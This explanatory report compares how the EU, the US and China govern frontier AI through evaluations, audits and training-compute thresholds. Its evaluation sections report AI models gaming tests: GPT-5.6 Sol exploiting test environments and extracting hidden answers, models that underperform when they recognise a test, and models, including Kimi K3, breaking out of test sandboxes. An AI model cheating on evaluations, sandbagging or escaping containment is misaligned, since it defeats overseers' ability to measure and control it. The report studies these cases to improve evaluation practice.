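# Fragmentation of AI evaluation and compute governance into parallel incompatible regimes

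## What a split in AI oversight is

Oversight of advanced AI splits when several authorities regulate the same models but do not accept one another's tests, records or decisions. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them and offer them across borders. One model can therefore be subject to European, American and Chinese rules, as well as those of individual US states.

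Governments agree on many general principles for AI but less on detailed rules. Forty-seven of them have endorsed the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, which cover matters such as fairness, safety and accountability. Fritz and Giardini, who run a public tracker of digital regulation, read 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements. Over 30% of China's requirements concerned fairness, compared with 15% of the EU's. Both wrote rules against discrimination, but China added content moderation where the EU added human oversight. The percentages are out of date because the count predates most of the rules now in force for frontier models. Their broader finding, that governments with shared aims still write different requirements, holds up better.

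### One model, three layers

Suppose a company in California trains a new frontier model and means to sell it in Europe and, through a partner, in China.

Its dealings with regulators start with hardware. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The evidence at this layer is a log of which chips ran, for how long and how hard. The company uses this log to calculate a total, though rules differ on what to include.

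Governments also control the chips themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The chipmaker Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. An authority may therefore want to know where chips are and who is renting them, as well as how much computation they performed.

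An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. The result depends heavily on elicitation and on the harness. Elicitation means prompting a model, giving it tools or tuning it so that the test shows what it can do. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A score alone is therefore weak evidence. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the testing of AI agents, gives the example of booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the flight was booked can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. A useful evaluation file includes the steps and the set-up as well as the result.

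The remaining layer concerns the company more than the model. In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer meets stated requirements. Accreditation formally recognizes that an auditor or laboratory is competent to do that kind of work. An auditor wants the developer's safety plan, records showing that staff followed it, and the incident log, whose quality depends on the developer's own monitoring. Oversight of the company continues after release. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that developers must monitor their models on the market and report incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents have been doing.

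The layers overlap. A compute total can determine whether the other duties apply, and an auditor will want to read the evaluation results. But one layer can split while another stays compatible. For example, two governments might count compute the same way and still refuse each other's auditors.

### Regimes, fragmentation and convergence

A regime consists of a set of rules, the bodies that apply them, and the evidence those bodies accept. Fragmentation occurs when several regimes cover the same matter and their bodies do not accept each other's evidence or decisions. Convergence occurs when these bodies come to accept more of each other's evidence, whether or not their written rules become more similar.

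Countries can converge on AI oversight without adopting one global rulebook. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the shipping container. Countries differ on which side of the road lorries use, on speed limits and on rest rules for drivers, yet the same container can travel through all of them. Each country can regulate as it likes as long as it does not require a container that other countries' cranes and railways cannot handle. The paper acknowledges that the example is simpler than AI, and the difference is large. A container's dimensions are easy to check, but there is no comparably simple way to measure how dangerous a model is, so regulators who want a standard format for AI evidence must first agree on what it should include.

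### Three degrees of difference

The working test of incompatibility is a practical one: could one file of evidence satisfy both authorities?

Rules are duplicative when a developer can satisfy both sets with the same work. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286, a state bill that died in 2026, used the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act. If both had become law, a developer could in principle have done the calculation once and sent it to two offices, which would have been a minor inconvenience.

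Rules are divergent when the second authority requires extra evidence. Incident reporting is the standard example. Fritz and Giardini found that reporting duties differ in deadline, content and addressee, so a company must write several notices about one event during an emergency. Suppose our Californian model escapes its test environment. The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises AI models, expects a report. HB 286 would have required another to a Utah state office within 15 days. At the US federal level, notifying the government is voluntary, one of ten practices described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The facts are the same in each case, and with enough work the company can comply with every rule.

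Conflicting rules leave no such option, since obeying one breaks the other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example given by panelist Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group. He said some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information needed to do so. Schruers was arguing for a single national standard, so he had reason to pick the starkest case. Whether the requirements truly conflict depends on the details. A company can check a user's age and delete the record if the law bans only keeping the data, but it cannot comply if the law bans collecting the data and allows no other way to verify age.

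A sharper conflict over frontier models may already exist out of public view. The US government has a voluntary framework under which developers can give it early access to their models. It had not published the framework when Conner (2026) examined it in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. One of his open questions is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models itself, so if the US terms forbid sharing, a developer who accepted them could not also open its model to the Commission. The developer could leave the framework, but that might cause it problems in Washington.

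### The same rule in different hands

Even if the EU and the United States adopted an identical test of a model's hacking skill, the AI Office would still have to decide whether to believe an American result. Matching the texts cannot settle that question, because it concerns who applies the rule.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Associated Press (AP) reported that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others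 think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

CAISI's results may all be correct, but a foreign regulator without access to the unpublished ones cannot check them and would have to take them on trust. Governments can remove the need for this case-by-case trust through mutual recognition, in which each agrees to accept tests or certificates from the other's approved bodies. Faveri and colleagues list mutual recognition among the aims of the international network that many government AI institutes formed in 2024.

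Distrust of the tester also occurs within one country. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His objection would apply even if private and government testers ran identical tests.

### The map in December 2026

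| Jurisdiction | What triggers duties | Who tests | Does the duty bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties if it poses "systemic risk" | The developer, with outside experts for very capable models; the Commission can also evaluate | Yes |
| US federal government | A finding by the National Security Agency (NSA), from a classified cyber benchmark | Federal agencies, if the developer gives access | No |
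| US states | Mainly training compute, in laws aimed at frontier models | Mainly the developer | Yes, where a state law is in force |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | The provider before launch; regulators can inspect | Yes, though the main frontier-safety framework is guidance |

Of the regimes compared here, the EU's is the firmest. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026. This year's widely reported postponement concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment software (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, with additional ones for models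 that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers may sign the EU's code of practice or meet its three chapters in some other way, so compliance files can differ somewhat even under this regime.

The "no" in the federal row is accurate but a little misleading. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA's director to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It invites developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that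 officials finalised the resulting framework in August but did not make it public. Yet the administration has also required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and developers deciding whether to volunteer are presumably aware of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the required suspension with the order's voluntary approach.

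The row for the US states combines several regimes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal to write new and proposed state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Its examples are SB 315 in Illinois, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 53 in California. For now the state laws stand. The federal government has tried to override them through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

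### Why the Chinese trigger differs in kind

A compute trigger depends on how much computation went into training a model. The developer reaches the threshold during training, perhaps months before anyone outside the company uses the model, and the total stays the same wherever the model is used. The Chinese trigger depends instead on what a company does with its model. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that duties depend mainly on whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that offers that public a modest chatbot has duties, while one that builds a far larger model and uses it only in-house may have none.

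China's binding rules in this area, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, also cover training once a company offers a public service. They apply to how the developer handled and labelled training data, and regulators can inspect the data and the algorithms. Offering the service determines who is answerable to regulators, and from when. Zhao sees this trigger weakening with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because releasing the parameters may not clearly count as providing a service. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses dangers that can arise before a public service is offered, such as models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is guidance and gives no independent evaluator a legal right to watch training.

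The American federal trigger instead depends on measured skill. A small, efficient model that is very good at hacking could fall below every compute threshold, count as a covered frontier model under the federal rule, and face no obligations under China's service rules until someone offers it to the Chinese public. When triggers differ this much, two authorities may never compare evidence, because only one of them has asked for any.

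China may soon add a trigger based more directly on the model itself. A draft from October would restrict exports of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Deploying such a model overseas would count as an export. The draft could still change, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports.

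American rules may change too. Gottheimer's bill would replace voluntary access with compulsory NSA review. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to set a common minimum for the states while letting stricter state laws stand. One of these bills would bring the United States closer to the EU by making duties binding, while the Chinese draft could make it harder for developers to take models abroad.

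## Why tests of the same model give different answers

The European AI Office and CAISI could both test how good our Californian model is at hacking and get different results, even if both had skilled staff, full access and no preference for a particular answer. A score reflects the many choices the tester makes as well as the model's ability.

### From question to decision

Each office must decide what it means by hacking skill. It could mean knowledge of computer security, the ability to break into a practice network unaided, or the advantage a beginner gains by using the model. The definition limits what anyone can claim from a test result. The *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends defining precisely and in advance what a test measures. Government testing bodies from ten members, including the EU, the UK and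 the US but not China, completed the guidance in July 2026.

Scores may differ widely depending on whether a model's safeguards are on during testing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them. Testing with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while testing after the developer has switched them off measures what someone could get by defeating them. Both measurements are useful.

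The offices then have to choose tasks. Public benchmarks are cheap and have existing scores for comparison, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Private tasks avoid that problem, but outsiders cannot inspect them. A test also stops separating strong models once they all solve nearly everything. Even with the same tasks and answers, the offices could report different margins of error if they used different statistical methods. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, applied a newer statistical method to the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

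An office that spends two months on elicitation will probably find more ability in a model than one that spends two weeks. A prompt that works well on one model can work poorly on another, and letting a model reason longer before it answers generally raises its score. But an office can also tune its prompts so closely to the test questions that the score no longer predicts performance on new ones.

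The harness can matter even more, as the ARC-AGI-3 results below show. So can the company that hosts the model, since one host may allow a shorter context or store the parameters at lower precision than another. If the two offices use different hosts, they may be testing materially different systems under the same name.

Offices can get different scores from the same model behavior because they count repeated attempts differently. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and each office gives it five independent attempts. If an office averages the attempts, the expected score is 20%. If one success in five is enough, a method called pass@5, it is 67%. If the model must succeed at least three times out of five, it is 6%. Pass@5 would suit an office worried about an attacker who can keep retrying, while a hospital that needs a dependable assistant would want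 something closer to the majority rule. Scores can also differ on tasks without a single right answer, because another AI model often does the grading and may grade differently from a human expert.

Even after this testing, neither office knows yet whether the model is dangerous. Someone has to decide what score is too high, because the scores have no natural threshold, and whether exceeding it should lead to a delayed release, tighter monitoring, or nothing for now. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a paper by INESIA, the French evaluation institute, which recommends that testers know which decision their work will inform, and which results would change it, before they choose their tests. This is good advice, but it also means that two authorities with different powers have reason to build different tests from the start.

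### ARC-AGI-3: what a harness can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. The benchmark therefore measures how efficiently a model learns a game as well as whether it finishes.

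In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new flagship model under two harnesses, which differ mainly in how they handle memory. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, in which the model writes notes and carries forward the ones it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

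| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result from each harness, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

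The table also shows that the steps of an evaluation interact. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points under the Standard harness (where, oddly, no reasoning beats a little), but only by about three under the Provider Adapter. A tester who had used only the adapter would conclude that effort settings hardly matter and might not report them.

The right number depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and the adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built. It plans to publish both results, clearly labelled. A regulator worried about misuse should probably care more about the higher figure, since a competent attacker would use any memory features available. But that figure is harder for an outsider to examine, because it depends on reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

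News reports sometimes omit which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement. TNW had itself published the mismatched comparison.

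ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities. But if scores on a hacking benchmark varied with the harness in the same way, and a law set a threshold of 80%, the choice of harness alone would determine whether Astra crossed it.

### Time horizons: what scoring can do

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures how long a software task a model can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, however quickly the model works.

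When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies prohibited in the task. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

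METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

The estimates vary so widely partly because the test suite has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. For a model this strong, the time horizon estimate depends mostly on the long tasks, so reclassifying a few attempts changes it substantially. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

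The choice also changes how the models rank. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol ranks below it with a horizon of 11.3 hours, but far above it with one of 270 hours.

Each treatment is defensible. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring how much engineering a model can do honestly. But for someone assessing hacking risk, extracting secret source code from a test environment is not obviously a failure. It is also not good evidence that the model could have done the long task whose answer it took. Reporting the exploit separately, with its own score, would make more sense than including it in a measure of task length. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might see a different rate.

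METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's risk framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A tester without those scores would have had much less evidence.

Testers could also interpret Sol's open misbehaviour differently. METR found it somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far less of it, since that model could have learned to hide it. Another competent tester could read the same transcripts as evidence that Sol was unsafe.

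### What the International Network has agreed

The July 2026 guidance grew out of a shorter list of agreed principles. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluations need clear objectives, that reports should let others repeat the work, and that testers should state their uncertainty. They did not agree on whether every test should start from a risk model (a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm) or on how flexible a report template should be.

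The longer document gives practical advice to outside testers who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. Its central rule is that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, while prompting may vary with the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know what a model is capable of should give it a prompt that works well for it, even if another model gets a different one.

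The rule on scoring is less strict than it sounds. The International Network also allows testers to refine a rubric after seeing early answers, and two institutes that refine the same rubric separately will end up with different ones. The Network lets testers choose between an average, pass@k and a majority rule, depending on what they want to measure. In the 20% example, that choice moved the score from 6% to 67%.

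Under the guidance on elicitation, testers should divide their questions into three groups: two to five questions for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that they do not look at until the final run. This stops them from tuning to the questions that produce the reported score, but it also makes that score less precise. With 100 questions, about 22 might remain for the final run, and a score of 50% would then have a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points either way. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions matters more.

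Under the guidance, testers should also keep full logs of what the model received and produced, along with its version, its host, every setting, and whether safeguards were on. They should run several trials of each question, because answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. They should check automatic graders against human judgement on a sample, and look for signs that the model has recognised it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. To deal with cheating, they should cut off the internet where the task does not need it, isolate the test environment, and scan the transcripts for loopholes. The guidance has no rule for scoring a task once the model has cheated on it, which was the difficulty METR faced.

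The list of exclusions is long. It includes:

- agent tests, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps, though many of the practices carry over;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's performance compared with, say, an internet search;
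- assessments that need specialist judgement, and the design of new tests;
- the interpretation of results.

The remaining agreement covers how to run and document an automated exam. It doesn't fully cover ARC-AGI-3 or METR's suite, because both test agents, and it also excludes most of the tests that bear directly on catastrophic risk. Members have not agreed on what score counts as dangerous or what action should follow from one. The agreement on records is still valuable because complete logs let a second institute that gets a different score find out why, which most published scores don't allow.

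Some of the remaining gaps will be hard to close. A Canadian paper that UK AISI summarises argues that methods should be as open as possible, but that sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons, should be withheld. Outsiders would then be unable to check the questions that most need outside checking. Members plan to work on agent tests next, which would at least bring the guidance closer to how frontier models now operate.

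### American, European and Chinese texts

The Network built its guidance largely on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI opened for public comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for evaluating language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks. The draft also has a section on analysing and reporting results, so it goes further than the international text on both agents and analysis. The Network uses "capability elicitation" for what the American draft calls "performance optimisation", but this difference should be harmless. The documents are close to duplicative in the sense used earlier, and a laboratory that followed one would have done most of the work for the other.

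The EU's code of practice has more legal weight. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a footnote in the International Network's guidance. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects the ability being tested and not a flaw in the set-up. METR's cheating problem is a failure of internal validity. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, which a regulator would have to argue about when choosing between ARC Prize's two harnesses. Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the work and get the same result.

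These standards apply to the finished evidence and leave the method fairly open. A developer could use the Network's procedures to meet them for an automated benchmark, but would need other procedures for an agent that might escape its test environment. European requirements can also be compatible with companies' existing practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary company, combines material from the EU chapter with common elements of developers' own safety policies.

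China's nearest counterpart, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, is a catalogue of risks with measures to counter them, followed by safety guidelines for developers and users and an appendix on managing agents. TC260 drafted it under the guidance of China's internet regulator and released it on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A laboratory could not run a benchmark from the framework. Test metrics for large models are in a separate national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型* (2025), which sorts them into measures of understanding and generation.

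The Network declined to interpret results, but China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) at least sets out how to grade risks by severity. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The same test score could therefore put a model in different grades depending on its use, whereas an American threshold on hacking skill would stay the same.

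Chinese and international texts describe surprisingly similar weaknesses in testing. TC260 cites reports of models that lowered their performance when they recognised a test, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also notes that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, while outsiders struggle to check a closed model's safeguards.

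Countries can agree on a list of problems and still lack good tests for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version of the framework called for an AI safety assessment system, but judged that the science of measurement was still immature in China and everywhere else.

### Does "safety" mean the same thing everywhere?

A more pessimistic view is that governments are not even trying to measure the same thing. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, argues that the United States and China use the same word for different threats. In this reading, Americans mean technology that escapes human control, while the Chinese government means technology that escapes the order of state and society. If that is right, two offices could agree on every detail of method and still have no use for each other's results.

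There is good evidence for part of this. According to the commentary, Framework 3.0 lists risks that American documents do not, including content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, and no American laboratory will test for that risk. China's national standard on generative AI extends "safety" to other matters. A translator's note to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, highlights procedures for keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of training data. The note also expresses doubt about how far China can enforce the stricter measures.

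American officials also bring national purposes to testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of CAISI's work in the Network. A test based on those aims would be awkward for Beijing to accept.

Europe fits the argument less well. Fritz and Giardini counted EU requirements on discrimination and human oversight, which suggest a broad idea of safety, closer in some ways to China's than to the United States'. But the EU also has a safety chapter specifically for the most capable models and belongs to the Network that wrote the joint guidance. One government can evidently hold both a broad and a narrow idea of safety and test for each separately.

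Chinese institutions also show interest in the hazards that preoccupy American ones, which is evidence against the idea that the two countries use the same words for different things. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a senior official at the internet regulator who called in September for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The OhmyNews commentary itself accepts that Framework 3.0 includes all the American-style catastrophic risks. The Chinese list of risks is longer than the American one and includes most of it.

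Priorities do differ. The same think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In the article The Standard carried, Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree" on the risks but frame and rank them differently. His group works with both communities and has some interest in finding common ground, but the published documents support his claim. These rankings affect testing, because an authority that considers a hazard remote will spend less on eliciting it and may tolerate a higher score before acting.

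The argument therefore holds for only some tests. A Chinese check for politically forbidden content has no American equivalent, so a developer entering China would have to produce that evidence separately. A test of whether a model breaks out of its sandbox could serve both governments. TC260 warns about this behaviour, and in August, according to researchers cited by The Standard, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed UK AISI's testing sandbox.

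Different ideas of safety cannot explain the widest gaps described here. ARC Prize used one definition of success when it recorded scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, and METR was measuring a single ability when it got results of 11.3 and 270 hours. Even if governments agreed completely on what they fear, they would still need to agree on a harness and on what to do when a model cheats.

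## How different rules count training compute

Regulators should find it easier to agree on training compute than on test scores, because two people with the same records and the same counting rules will reach roughly the same total. But laws in Europe and the United States set different thresholds, and their rules for which operations to count are either different or missing.

### Two ways to estimate the total

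A developer can estimate the total from the model or from the chips.

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how its parameters should change. Training compute, C, is therefore roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose our Californian model has 500 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training then takes 6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13), or 6×10^25, operations.

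The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so entering the full parameter count would greatly overstate their training compute.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, N, by the time they ran in seconds, L, their peak speed, H, and the share of that speed they achieved, U:

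C = N × L × H × U

Suppose the developer used 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 88 days, or 7.6 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the chips averaged 40% of that peak. The total is 20,000 × (7.6×10^6) × (9.89×10^14) × 0.4, which again comes to about 6×10^25 operations.

Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. If the developer had assumed 50%, as the European Commission does in two of its worked examples, the estimate for the same run would have been 7.5×10^25. Chips also do work that the model-based formula leaves out, such as recalculating intermediate results to save memory. The guidelines let developers exclude that work, so someone starting from chip logs may have to subtract it.

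Developers may use either method, or another one, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. American state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. Most AI training uses floating-point arithmetic, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), so this difference has little practical effect for now.

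### The European thresholds

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must estimate the total before starting the main training run and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

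A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute, but the developer bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A much lower figure helps decide whether something is a general-purpose model at all. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The threshold is only an indicator, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition. The consultation paper of April 2025 had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, but the Commission raised the figure tenfold by July after deciding that several of its low-compute examples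 were academic or non-profit research models and did not represent the market.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. If the modifier does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knew this could use ten times as much compute before acquiring any duties. The rule is therefore stricter for developers whose suppliers do not disclose training compute, which seems odd.

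The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main training run begins, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's modifications therefore never start a new compute count.

The 10^25 threshold is in the Act, while the 10^23 indicator, the one-third rule and most of the counting details come from the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who counts differently should expect the Commission to dispute the count.

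### California, New York and a revoked federal order

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The counting rule has no margin of error, formula or list of exclusions.

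A company can become a frontier developer before its training compute reaches the threshold, because the definition covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model or its outputs, if the larger model was a frontier model and the distilled one cost more than $5 million in compute. The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, dropped the cost test and the distillation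 rule and adopted California's definition almost word for word.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California use the same compute threshold but attach different duties to it. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

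The 10^26 figure appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers training models above that level to report to the federal government on their models and security. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether compute spent on fine-tuning counted. California and New York have settled that question. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists the order as revoked. Its successor on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, relies on measured hacking skill instead of compute.

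### No equivalent in China's main rules

Neither the Interim Measures nor TC260's framework appears to use a training-compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos report that a 2024 draft AI law listed compute, alongside parameters and scale of use, as a way to identify foundation models that need closer oversight. But scholars wrote that draft, and the passage gave no figure.

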